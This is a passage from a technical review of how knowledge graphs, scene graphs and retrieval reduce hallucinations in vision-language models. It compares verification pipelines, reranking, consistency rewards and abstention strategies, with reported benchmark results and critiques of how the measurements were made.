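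1. **Extraction.** A program or a language model splits the draft into claims, and it may miss some. If it looks only for names, it never checks the year. In Hossain's sample output, the extractor labels "UNESCO World Heritage Site" as an organisation, and looking up that name can't show whether the fort is one. Some claims don't fit into triples at all. In samples from two image test sets and one audio set, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, found that 74% to 87% of claims did.

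2. **Matching.** The system links each name to an entry, usually by accepting the closest one above a similarity threshold. A low threshold may accept the botanical garden in Bengaluru for "Lalbagh", and a high one may reject an alternative spelling of the fort's name.

3. **Comparison.** The graph supports the mosque and contradicts the year. It neither supports nor contradicts the gardens, so a system that treats missing facts as false would delete a true claim.

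4. **Action.** The system edits, replaces or withholds the draft. An edit can fail even with good evidence. Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, describe eight questions about the positions of objects on which their system had the right evidence but the language model that edits the answers didn't apply it.

Even if every step works, the answer can still be wrong. If the VLM identifies the building in a photograph as "the Red Fort in Delhi", the graph confirms only that the Red Fort is in Delhi. The system has to process the image again to check whether it shows the Red Fort.

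### Hossain's test on 100 captions

Hossain tested this method on captions from Qwen2-VL-2B, the 2-billion-parameter VLM that got about 69% of entity mentions wrong. The language-processing program spaCy extracts the names from each caption. The system looks for an exact match for each name in the graph. If there is none, it takes the closest entry, provided the similarity is at least 0.85. It then checks the relations between the matched entities and adds the verified facts to a prompt for a corrected caption.

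On 100 images, the original captions contained 55 hallucinated entities and the corrected captions 38. Hossain reports a reduction of 31.8%, but these counts give 30.9%.

The definition of a hallucinated entity is a bigger problem. Hossain's criteria included absence from the graph, which Hossain had built by hand, and a match below 0.85. The full dataset deliberately includes landmarks that the graph lacks, so a landmark's correct name could count as a hallucination, and deleting it could count as an improvement. People also labelled all the entities, which may have prevented some of these mistakes, but Hossain doesn't explain how their labels affected the count.

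Hossain also didn't report how many correct names the system removed, or compare it with a simpler method, such as asking the VLM to rewrite its caption without a graph. The captions agreed better with the graph afterward, but the number of false statements removed is uncertain.

Hossain also compared three ways of writing the facts:

- Triples, such as (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka).
- A hierarchical tree, in which "capital of Bangladesh" appears under "Dhaka", which appears under "Lalbagh Fort".
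- Bullet points, each giving one attribute of the fort.

Entity accuracy in the table is the share of names the system handled correctly, either by matching a real one or by flagging a false one. The next column gives the share of claims it verified correctly. People rated how well the captions read.

| Format | Entity accuracy | Claims verified | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.2 |
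| Hierarchical tree | 78.1% | 73.2% | 4.1 |
| Bullet points | 65.7% | 61.8% | 4.3 |

The tree did best at checking and slightly worse on coherence. However, the formats may not have contained the same facts. In Hossain's examples, the tree has four facts while the triples and the bullet points have three each, and the bullet points leave out the link from Dhaka to Bangladesh. The sample was also small. If 55 hallucinated entities were 69% of all mentions, the captions contained about 80 names, and the tree's lead over triples was about five names. Hossain reports that using all three formats together left 27% fewer hallucinated entities than triples alone.

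### Checking the draft against the picture

A scene graph can reveal faithfulness errors that a knowledge graph misses. RelCheck takes a draft from LLaVA v1, a VLM from 2023, and collects three kinds of evidence from the image. An object detector and a VLM check objects and their attributes, a scene-graph model proposes relations such as (cat, wearing, hat), and a program uses the objects' coordinates to work out which are left of, right of, above or below others. A language model then edits the draft.

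Patil and colleagues tested answers about position by asking two complementary questions about each of 30 images. On its own, LLaVA didn't get both questions right for any image. Checking only objects and attributes raised this to 11 images, and the full system raised it to 18. On the test's 200-point scale, the coordinates added 16.7 points and the scene graph another 13.3, while a stronger editing model alone added only 1.7.

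Correction also removed true claims. When an object was in the picture, LLaVA's original answers correctly confirmed it 98.2% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the corrected answers. Overall accuracy on the hardest questions still rose from 62.2% to 81.4%, because LLaVA had been answering yes to almost everything. The object detector seems to cause most of the lost true claims, since the version without relations did no better (79.2%). If the detector misses an object, the system treats it as absent. *RelCheck* uses the scene graph more cautiously, instructing the editing model not to treat a missing relation as evidence against a claim.

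The checker can also be wrong. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a VLM used as a checker may hallucinate too, and that a detector's confidence is not the probability that an object is present.

A checker that reads the draft first may repeat the draft's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' system, TIGER, therefore has the VLM write triples describing what it sees before any draft exists. The VLM later separately converts the draft into triples, and a program compares the two lists. The VLM then rewrites the least supported claims, and the process repeats.

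In a test on ordinary photographs, 7.0% of the original captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. The rate was 8.0% when the VLM criticised and revised its own captions, 7.0% with separate lists, and 5.0% when the program also scored the claims. The rise to 8.0% is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that self-correction adds invented objects. But the revised captions were clearly less similar to human-written ones than the originals were.

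TIGER still did better than the unrevised VLM when 30% of the graph's observed facts were deleted or the same number of false ones were added. But it took 199 seconds per caption, compared with 39 for the VLM alone.

### Reranking several drafts

Instead of editing one draft, a system can generate several and choose the one that the graph supports best. For a draft y with m claims c₁ to cₘ, a general grounding score is

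G(y) = (1/m) × Σᵢ [support(cᵢ) − λ × conflict(cᵢ)]

The system then chooses the draft with the highest total

score(y) = Q(y) + μ × G(y)

Q(y) is the VLM's own score for the draft, such as its average log-probability per token. The weight λ sets how heavily contradictions count, and μ sets how much the graph counts relative to the VLM.

TIGER has one way to calculate the two parts of G. Support is the claim's similarity to the closest fact in the graph, and other claims about the same entity can add to it. Conflict is high when a claim and a fact have the same subject and relation but different objects, such as two different starting years for the same fort. TIGER combines support and conflict into a risk, (1 − support) + λ × conflict, which it uses to choose claims for repair. A draft's average risk is therefore 1 − G.

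The score can favour drafts with little content. Suppose that λ is 1, that the drafts have equal Q, and that support and conflict are each either 0 or 1:

| Draft | Claims | G |
|---|---|---|
| "Lalbagh Fort is in Dhaka and was begun in 1578" | One supported, one contradicted | 0 |
| "Lalbagh Fort is in Dhaka and has formal gardens" | One supported, one missing from the graph | 0.5 |
| "Lalbagh Fort is in Dhaka" | One supported | 1 |

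The reranker picks the shortest draft, even if the user asked when construction began and that draft doesn't say. It therefore also needs to measure whether each draft answers the question, and it can't help if every draft contains the same error.

HalluciGuard-eye, the system with a graph of eye diseases, also uses reranking. Zhao and colleagues tested three rerankers without graphs on the photographs described above. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object changed from 7.0% to 6.0%, 8.0% or 13.0%, depending on the scoring model. Reranking can therefore increase hallucinations if the scores are based on something other than accuracy.

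### Rewarding consistency during training

Developers can also do the checking during training, so that the VLM needs no graph when it answers. Liang, An and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO-v2*, did this for questions about chest X-rays. They used reinforcement learning, as MMKG-R1 does, on Phi-4-multimodal, a small VLM that they had already fine-tuned on such questions. For each training question, the VLM writes eight attempts, each with an explanation and an answer. A program extracts entities and triples from the explanation, such as (tube, located at, chest), and compares them with those from a reference explanation. The reward is

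R = R_answer + 0.5 × R_entities + 0.5 × R_relations

R_answer depends on whether the answer is right. The other two are Jaccard indices, the number of items the two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If an attempt mentions an effusion, the left lung and a pacemaker, while the reference mentions an effusion, the left lung and an opacity, then R_entities is 2/4, or 0.5.

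The table shows results with 1,000 training examples. GPT-4o judged the explanations. Overlap is the F1 score, which combines the share of the VLM's entities and triples that are in the reference with the share of the reference's entities and triples that the VLM included.

| Reward | Right answers | Right answers with a correct explanation | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 75.2% | 44.0% | 0.440 |
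| Answer only | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.437 |
| Graph consistency only | 77.8% | 47.0% | 0.449 |
| Both | 82.8% | 48.7% | 0.450 |

Rewarding only the answer produced more right answers but fewer correct explanations. Adding the graph reward raised accuracy by another 2.3 percentage points and the share of correct explanations by 7.2. Even then, about 34% of all responses had a right answer with an explanation that GPT-4o judged at least partly wrong. Overlap with the reference barely changed, although the reward measures something close to it.

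With 5,000 examples, accuracy reached 86.0%. Liang and colleagues don't report a run of that size without the graph reward, so the graph's share of the gain is unknown.

The graphs came from explanations that GPT-4o wrote after receiving the question, the right answer and the radiologist's report. They are therefore not an established source of medical facts, and any errors GPT-4o made became part of the standard. The reward also falls when the VLM mentions a real finding that the reference leaves out.

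### Refusing to answer

If a system can't find support for a draft, it can reply "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs w points. If p is the probability that the draft is right, answering is worthwhile when

p − w(1 − p) > 0, or p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%.

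The KDD Cup 2025, a data-mining competition, tested this trade-off. Its questions were mostly factual and concerned images often taken with smart glasses (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *CRAG-MM*). The score, called truthfulness, was the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Task 1 supplied a graph that returned facts about pictures similar to the user's. Teams had to use Meta's Llama models.

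*Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes Team CRUISE's entry, which was built around verification and came third in Task 1. The VLM answers once with the retrieved facts and once without. It then checks whether the two answers agree, breaks the question into parts and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The system gives the answer only if the two versions agree and the confidence is at least 0.9, or 1.0 when it found no facts. It also declines to answer questions about current events if retrieval was poor.

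In *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, team y3h2 (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) trained 65 simple classifiers to recognise wrong answers from the VLM's internal activity. The team used no graph or other outside source. The system refused to answer unless the classifiers' average estimated probability that the answer was right exceeded 0.65.

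These are the teams' own tests. The two teams used different questions, so only rows from the same team are comparable.

| System | Right | Refused | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE, VLM alone | 25.0% | 15.4% | 59.6% | −34.6% |
| CRUISE, retrieval without checks | 27.9% | 9.6% | 62.5% | −34.6% |
| CRUISE, agreement check only | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 4.8% |
| CRUISE, full system | 14.4% | 82.7% | 2.9% | 11.5% |
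| y3h2, VLM alone | 20.7% | 5.8% | 73.5% | −52.8% |
| y3h2, with classifiers | 8.2% | 87.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% |

Both teams nearly eliminated wrong answers but also lost about half or more of the right ones. CRUISE's percentages match a test of 104 questions, so its final score comes from 15 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The top three scores in Task 1 after human marking were 12.8%, 8.4% and 6.7%, so CRUISE, in third place, scored lower in the competition than in its own test.

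Under CRUISE's agreement rule, the system refuses to answer if the retrieved facts change the VLM's answer. The graph can therefore confirm the VLM's original answer but can't correct it, even though unknown facts were the largest source of errors in Vo and colleagues' tests.

The official results suggest that declining to answer mattered more than the graph. *Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the automatically marked scores for Task 1. The paper's own team, BlackPearl, scored 4.3% with the graph, only slightly more than the 3.6% that y3h2 scored without it. Adding retrieval had raised BlackPearl's score from 1% to 2%. The rest of the gain came from extra training data, in which the team replaced the VLM's wrong answers with "I don't know" and reworded the others.

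Too much training of this kind can make a VLM refuse questions it could answer. In Task 3, which consists of conversations, adding refusals to the training data raised Zhang and colleagues' score from 7.0% to 13.2%. Two improvements to retrieval then raised it to 15.1%, and reducing the share of refusals raised it to 17.6%. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that db3, which won the task, also trained its VLM to refuse. On the automatically marked leaderboard, db3 answered 31.9% of questions correctly and 14.7% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest.

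How systems rank depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On single questions, Wang and colleagues report that a winning CRAG-MM entry was right 29.3% of the time and wrong 9.6%, while GPT-5 with web search was right 62.7% of the time and wrong 30.5%, though the two systems answered different parts of the test set. GPT-5 had the higher truthfulness score, 32.2% against 19.7%. But if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the credit for a right one, the CRAG-MM entry, a small model that often refuses to answer, scores higher.

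### When the graph lacks a fact

A system that refuses to answer whenever the graph lacks support for a draft treats the graph as complete. This is the closed-world assumption, under which anything not in the database is false. The open-world assumption suits knowledge graphs better, because a missing fact may be true or false.

Even when a graph is fairly good, many of the claims it doesn't support may be true. Suppose a VLM makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and the graph contains half of the true claims and none of the false ones. The system then finds no support for 60 claims, 40 of which are true. Withholding all 60 removes every error but also half of the true claims. If the graph contained 95% of the true claims, the system would withhold 24 claims, only 4 of them true.

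A fact can also be in the graph without reaching the checker. The CRAG-MM graph covers 93% of the entities in the questions, but a search with the whole photograph finds the right one only 52% of the time. When a claim lacks support in this test, the cause is therefore often failed retrieval. Better recognition would help, but Xia and colleagues found that even GPT-4o could name only 40% of the entities correctly. The graph may also lack the particular fact even when it covers the entity.

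A more careful checker separates contradicted claims from unsupported ones. It can reject 1578 if the graph gives 1678, because construction of the fort began only once, but a graph that lists a mosque doesn't rule out gardens, since a fort can have both. TIGER's risk score partly reflects this difference. With λ = 1, a claim with no support has a risk of 1, while one that the graph also contradicts has a risk of up to 2. CRUISE's instructions are stricter. The VLM must give a confidence of 0 to any answer that depends on knowledge found in neither the retrieved facts nor the image, so the system withholds such an answer even when the VLM has remembered it correctly.

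## How much errors fall on general factual questions

Most studies of graph retrieval report accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. Refusals and false statements lower accuracy equally, so a system that refuses less often can become more accurate while also making more false statements. The size of the reported benefit therefore depends partly on what each study measures.

### What the scores count

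Accuracy depends on how answers are marked. Encyclopedic VQA uses BERT Matching, in which a trained language model checks whether an answer means the same as the reference. InfoSeek's marking is stricter for names and dates but allows a margin for numbers. Wan used Llama 3.1 70B to mark answers to questions about long documents, and people agreed with its marking on 96.0% of a sample of 251.

Object-hallucination tests measure whether a model mentions things that are not in the picture. One of them, CHAIR, compares captions with lists of the objects in each image. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) gives its two formulas:

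CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRᵢ is the fraction of the objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. If a caption mentions a gate, a man and a dog, and the photograph shows only the gate and the man, the score is 1/3. A caption that mentions only the gate gets a perfect 0, although it leaves out the man. Another test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Some of its original labels were wrong, so *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses corrected ones for part of the test. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), researchers have no standard measure of faithfulness and usually report several.

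Neither test checks dates or the names of architects. A system could correct every factual error in its answers without improving its CHAIR score, or improve the score without correcting any of those errors. The accuracy figures for encyclopedic questions below therefore don't show whether graph retrieval reduces invented objects.

A hallucination rate can cover both kinds of error, but answers have to be checked against some standard of truth. If that standard is the graph that supplied the facts, the measurement is partly circular. Suppose a graph wrongly dates Lalbagh Fort to 1687. Without retrieval, a VLM answers 1678, and the test counts a hallucination because the answer differs from the graph. With retrieval, the VLM copies 1687 and the test counts a supported answer, so the measured rate falls even though the answer got worse. Such a rate shows whether the VLM follows the facts it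 receives, but not whether those facts are true. Hossain's caption experiment has this weakness, and MKG-RAG-Bench also takes its reference answers from the graph under test.

Encyclopedic VQA is less circular. Its reference answers come from Wikipedia articles, so a system loses points if it extracts a wrong fact from an article. But the collection the system searches includes those same articles, so it always contains the answer, which it may not for a real user's question.

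### When right and wrong answers increase together

A model's accuracy can rise even as it makes more false statements. In *CRAG* (2024), a text-only test, retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 33.5% to 35.9% but also raised its share of wrong answers from 13.5% to 28.2%. The model declined 53.0% of the questions without retrieval and 35.9% with it, and most of the additional answers were wrong.

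CRAG-MM, the multimodal successor used in the KDD Cup, also counts refusals and wrong answers separately. Its graph contains 68,000 images of 26,000 entities. A search returns images similar to the user's, along with stored facts such as a skyscraper's architect and opening date. Wang and colleagues tested three VLMs without retrieval, with this graph, and with the graph plus web pages. The last column of the table shows wrong answers as a share of all answers, excluding refusals.

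| Model | Retrieval | Right | Refused | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | None | 28.2% | 39.1% | 32.8% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Graph | 13.5% | 71.0% | 15.6% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Graph and web | 30.1% | 50.1% | 19.8% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 36.6% | 38.0% | 25.4% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Graph | 37.9% | 36.8% | 25.3% | 40% |
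| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Graph and web | 49.9% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 37.4% | 43.7% | 19.0% | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini | Graph | 39.3% | 43.9% | 16.8% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | Graph and web | 48.7% | 34.1% | 17.2% | 26% |

The graph halved the number of wrong answers Llama gave, but also the number of right ones, so when Llama did answer, it was wrong just as often as before. GPT-5 mini benefited slightly on both counts, and Gemini hardly changed. A study that reported only the hallucination rate would have made Llama's result look like a success.

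Web pages helped more, raising Gemini's share of right answers by 13.3 percentage points. Its share of wrong answers also rose, by 2.1 points, because it declined fewer questions, but the answers it gave were more reliable on average.

The graph helped so little partly because of the failed image searches described earlier and partly because it lacks some of the answers. Cropping the pictures by hand only raised the share of entities found from 52% to 58%. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (2026) also identifies image retrieval as a weak point and uses an object detector to crop the pictures.

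Systems with similar truthfulness, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, can have very different error rates. GPT-5 mini with the graph and web pages scored 31.5%, close to the 32.2% of GPT-5 with its own web search, but it was wrong much less often (17.2% against 30.5%).

### The gains from mKG-RAG

Yuan and colleagues report the most detailed results for a graph system on encyclopedic questions. They tested mKG-RAG on about 5,800 questions from Encyclopedic VQA and 73,000 from InfoSeek. LLaVA-MORE, a VLM built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, generated the answers.

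| System | Fine-tuned | Encyclopedic VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE alone | No | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| mKG-RAG | No | 26.1% | 32.1% |
| Document RAG | Yes | 26.5% | – |
| mKG-RAG | Yes | 36.3% | 40.5% |

mKG-RAG raised accuracy on Encyclopedic VQA by 20.3 percentage points, about half from adding retrieval and half from fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues don't report results for a fine-tuned LLaVA-MORE without retrieval, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from fine-tuning came from using the evidence better and how much from practice with this type of question. The comparison with document RAG is fairer because both systems had the same kind of fine-tuning, and there mKG-RAG scored 9.8 points higher.

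The best version still failed to answer 63.7% of the questions correctly, about a quarter less than the 84.0% for LLaVA-MORE alone. The number of false statements may have fallen by more or less than a quarter, because the scores don't separate false statements from refusals.

mKG-RAG also helped ten other VLMs without any fine-tuning. The gains on Encyclopedic VQA ranged from 5.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-VL2 to 11.2 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with an average of 8.7. Size made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL gained 9.3 points with 3 billion parameters, 8.8 with 7 billion and 9.2 with 32 billion.

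The choice of VLM mattered about as much as fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 Vision, the 11-billion-parameter model that also built the graph, reached 38.5% without fine-tuning, above the fine-tuned LLaVA-MORE's 36.3%. Yuan and colleagues compared these ten VLMs only with their own unaided answers, so the gains show that retrieving something helps, but not that a graph works better than passages.

### What the links in the graph contribute

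Yuan and colleagues also changed one part of the fine-tuned system at a time. The next table includes two versions that search the graph with CLIP instead of the retriever they trained.

| Change | Encyclopedic VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 40.5% |
| No expansion to neighbouring entities | 35.0% | 40.1% |
| CLIP searches the graph with the question and a caption | 34.9% | 29.1% |
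| CLIP searches the graph with the photograph | 31.0% | 28.3% |
| CLIP finds the ten articles with the photograph | 31.6% | 38.4% |
| Passage search replaces graph search | 28.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the graph search with a passage search lowered scores by 8.1 points on Encyclopedic VQA and 7.5 on InfoSeek. The passage search used only the question and a caption, without the trained retriever. The version in the third row of results is a closer comparison, because it searches the graph with the same information. It beat the passage search by 6.7 points on Encyclopedic VQA but did worse by 3.9 on InfoSeek.

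Even this comparison is approximate, because the two searches may use different text encoders, but it suggests the graph wasn't enough by itself. On InfoSeek, the full system beat the passage search only when it used the trained retriever, which could presumably have searched passages too.

Removing expansion lowered scores by at most 1.3 points. Expansion moves from one entity to its neighbours, which a plain list of facts doesn't allow, so most of the graph's benefit may come from breaking long articles into short, labelled entries that are easier to match with a question. A list of the same entries with no links between them might do nearly as well, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test one.

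Removing expansion doesn't remove every link, because the ten items that the search selects can include relations, each of which joins two entities. Expansion should matter more when the search selects fewer items, but it didn't make up for selecting only one. mKG-RAG scored 29.2% with one item, 35.1% with five, 36.3% with ten and 36.9% with twenty.

Accuracy rose from 15.8% to 38.4% on single-hop questions, but only from 17.1% to 26.7% on two-hop ones. If the links accounted for most of the improvement, two-hop questions should have improved more. However, the second hop often leads to a different article, and mKG-RAG can follow it only if that article is among the ten it retrieved for the photograph. Because this limit comes from the system's design, the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from links in systems such as VISPATH that search one hop at a time.

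### Document systems have caught up

These tests used a simple version of document RAG. More elaborate document systems nearly matched mKG-RAG in Yuan and colleagues' own comparison. On InfoSeek, ReflectiVA scored 40.1% and mR²AG, which also has a VLM pick out the relevant passages, scored 40.2%, against 40.5% for mKG-RAG. On entities absent from the training data, both scored 39.8%, slightly ahead of mKG-RAG's 39.6%. On Encyclopedic VQA, ReflectiVA scored 35.5% and mKG-RAG 36.3%. With 5,800 questions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

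Newer document systems report higher scores:

| System | Retrieves | Encyclopedic VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| mKG-RAG, fine-tuned | Graph and passages | 36.3% | 40.5% |
| DBAgent | Documents | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| WikiSeeker | Documents | 55.6% | 44.7% |
| Best results with KBMR | Documents | 54.7% | 50.8% |

*Learning to Search* (2026) describes DBAgent, which decides at each step whether to search by image, search by text or answer. *WikiSeeker* (2026) trains a small VLM to rewrite the search query. The last row gives the highest scores Xu and colleagues obtained with their retriever for recognising entities.

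These figures come from different papers, which makes Encyclopedic VQA scores hard to compare. EchoSight scores 24.9% in Yuan and colleagues' table and 41.3% in a later one, though in both it uses the same language model and finds articles by matching pictures. WikiSeeker's 55.6% also seems to cover only single-hop questions, on which mKG-RAG scored 38.4%. Differences between the papers are still unlikely to explain all of WikiSeeker's 17-point lead over mKG-RAG, which shows at least that a system can do well without a graph.

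The document systems improved mainly by finding the right article more often. Rewriting the query raised WikiSeeker's accuracy on Encyclopedic VQA from 42.4% to 53.9%, a larger gain than mKG-RAG got from its graph search. *Learning to Search* also tested models that were given the correct Wikipedia page. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no special training, answered 78.3% of single-hop questions in Encyclopedic VQA, and DBAgent answered 80.9%. On InfoSeek, DBAgent answered only 62.1%. A better way of organising the facts within an article might help with the questions DBAgent still missed, about 19% on the first test and 38% on the second.

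### MG2-RAG: a graph that ranks passages

*MG2-RAG* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searches a graph but gives the VLM ordinary passages. It also avoids using a VLM to extract triples, the most resource-intensive part of building a graph. Instead, a language-processing program finds the entities in each passage and connects those that are grammatically related. A segmentation model then outlines the parts of the accompanying images that match each entity's name. The graph contains passages, whole images, and entities with their image regions.

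For a question and photograph, the system first gives every node a relevance score based on its similarity to them. It then spreads the scores along the links with a method called personalised PageRank:

r_next = α × W × r + (1 − α) × r₀

Here r is the list of current scores and r₀ is the list of starting scores. W divides each node's score among its neighbours, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the scores spread. If a photograph strongly matches the image region for Lalbagh Fort, passages linked to the fort get higher relevance scores even if they share few words with the question. The process repeats until the scores settle, and the VLM receives the highest-scoring passages.

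Building the graph with this approach was on average 43 times faster than with the best competing graph system, and processing 100,000 articles took 63 hours.

MG2-RAG had only a small advantage over document retrieval. With the same language model, it scored 47.8% on Encyclopedic VQA and EchoSight scored 47.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On InfoSeek it led by 2.2 points, 32.6% to 30.4%. Much of the system's strength comes from the encoder that Dai and colleagues use for similarity. When that encoder alone compared photographs with text, it ranked the correct article first for 42.0% of Encyclopedic VQA questions, compared with 44.9% for the complete graph system.

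The links appear to help more in an ablation on a smaller collection of 5,000 articles. When Dai and colleagues removed the spreading of scores, answer accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.7%. The correct article came first for only 25.5% of questions instead of 57.8%, but it was among the first five almost as often (76.0% instead of 83.1%). Spreading the scores thus mainly improved the order of the results. The ablation doesn't show how much the relations between entities contributed, because it removed the effect of all the links together, including the many that only connect a passage to its pictures and entities.

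Retrieval from a graph can also lower a model's score. On the same 5,000 articles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 23.2% without retrieval, but 15.2% with VaLiK's method and 16.5% with MMGraphRAG's. Neither method was designed for an encyclopedia. With MG2-RAG, the same VLM scored 53.4%.

### Long documents with figures and tables

MMGraphRAG was designed for questions about a single long document. Its lead over document RAG on DocBench varies by question type. All four systems in this table use Llama 3.1 70B, and MMGraphRAG also uses a VLM for the pictures.

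| System | Text questions | Questions involving pictures or tables | Unanswerable questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 52.9% | 18.8% | 81.5% | 44.7% |
| Document RAG | 79.9% | 32.1% | 70.2% | 61.0% |
| Text-only graph | 73.5% | 24.4% | 76.6% | 54.7% |
| MMGraphRAG | 80.0% | 86.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% |

MMGraphRAG and document RAG performed equally well on text questions. Nearly all of the difference between them came from questions involving pictures or tables, for which document RAG received no pictures. The text-only graph did worse than document RAG on both kinds of question, so these results give no evidence that putting text into a graph helps by itself.

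Studies of text-only systems report similar results. *LinearRAG* measured the relevance of the retrieved material at 62.9% for document RAG and between 36.9% and 54.6% for the graph systems, which followed weak links to loosely related passages. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) concludes that document RAG suits questions about separate facts, while graphs suit questions that require connecting several pieces of information.

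Wrong responses to unanswerable questions are this test's closest measure of invented answers. Retrieval made the models less cautious. Document RAG raised overall accuracy by 16.3 points, but it also raised the rate of these wrong responses from 18.5% to 29.8%. MMGraphRAG raised it to 25.0%.

Wan also compared MMGraphRAG with M3DocRAG, which is a better test of the graph because M3DocRAG retrieves images of whole pages and so has access to the figures. On MMLongBench, MMGraphRAG answered 26.5% of the questions correctly and M3DocRAG 21.0%. MMGraphRAG did better on tables (27.1% against 20.1%) but worse on text (24.6% against 30.0%) and on questions that draw on several pages (12.5% against 14.8%). The largest difference was on unanswerable questions, where MMGraphRAG was right 35.1% of the time and M3DocRAG 5.8%. In this comparison, the graph's main benefit was fewer invented answers, although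 MMGraphRAG still got about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions wrong.

*Multi-Granularity Context-Enhanced RAG over Multimodal Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) improves how MMGraphRAG reads figures. The original system interprets each figure using only the text next to it, but the explanation of a figure often appears many pages later. The new version, CEMMKG, finds every sentence that mentions the figure and gives it to the VLM with the sentences before and after it, plus a summary of the document. The VLM uses this text to convert the figure into entities and relations. The sentences also help match those entities to the ones in the text.

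They tested CEMMKG on questions from MMLongBench that depend heavily on visual content:

| Text added for each figure | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None (MMGraphRAG) | 23.6% |
| Sentences that mention the figure | 26.4% |
| Document summary | 28.3% |
| Summaries of the paragraphs that mention the figure, and document summary | 31.1% |
| Sentences that mention the figure, and document summary | 34.9% |

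Adding more text did not always help. With full paragraphs instead of sentences, the score on a measure that gives partial credit was 22.6%, slightly below MMGraphRAG's 24.2%, probably because the paragraphs contained too much unrelated to the figure.

The percentages match a test of 106 questions, so the best version answered 12 more correctly than MMGraphRAG. Seven of those 12 weren't labelled as questions about figures, tables or charts, so it is less certain that better reading of figures explains the gain. But smaller gains on two other sets support the result. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 71.1% on DocBench's academic papers and from 60.3% to 66.8% on SPIQA, a set of questions about scientific papers. When Wu and colleagues added the same sentences to RAG-Anything, another graph system, accuracy on questions that refer across pages rose from 28.9% to 35.6%.

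All these comparisons are between one graph and another. Like the experiments on MMKG-R1's extractor, they show that a better graph gives better answers. But none of them includes a document system, so they don't show whether the improved graph is worth building.

### Whether newer models gain less

Most of the VLMs in these experiments are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Dai and colleagues also tested MG2-RAG with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Qwen3.5-27B, from 2026. The table compares these two models with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ScienceQA contains school science questions, and in CrisisMMD, models classify posts about disasters. Brackets show the share of each model's errors that retrieval removed.

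| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic VQA | 23.2% → 48.6% (33%) | 25.7% → 52.2% (36%) | 40.3% → 60.3% (34%) |
| InfoSeek | 23.7% → 35.5% (15%) | 18.3% → 37.9% (24%) | 29.3% → 39.3% (14%) |
| ScienceQA | 87.5% → 89.3% (14%) | 97.3% → 97.9% (19%) | 96.3% → 97.0% (19%) |
| CrisisMMD | 51.4% → 54.9% (7%) | 56.0% → 59.1% (7%) | 59.2% → 61.7% (6%) |

Retrieval adds fewer percentage points when a model already answers most questions correctly. On ScienceQA, both newer models were nearly perfect without retrieval and gained less than one point from it. On Encyclopedic VQA, GPT-5.2 started far ahead of the others and gained 20 points, compared with 25 or 26 for the two Qwen models.

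How much retrieval helps depends less on a model's release date than on the facts it learned in training. Qwen3.5-27B is newer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it did no better on InfoSeek without retrieval and gained more from retrieval. As a share of the remaining errors, the benefit hardly shrank, since retrieval removed about a third of the errors on Encyclopedic VQA for all three models.

Stronger models are now available, so the gain in points has probably shrunk further, except on obscure subjects. Dai and colleagues didn't pair GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5-27B with document retrieval, so their results show that newer models still benefit from looking things up in an encyclopedia, but not that they benefit from a graph.

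## Evidence from medical images

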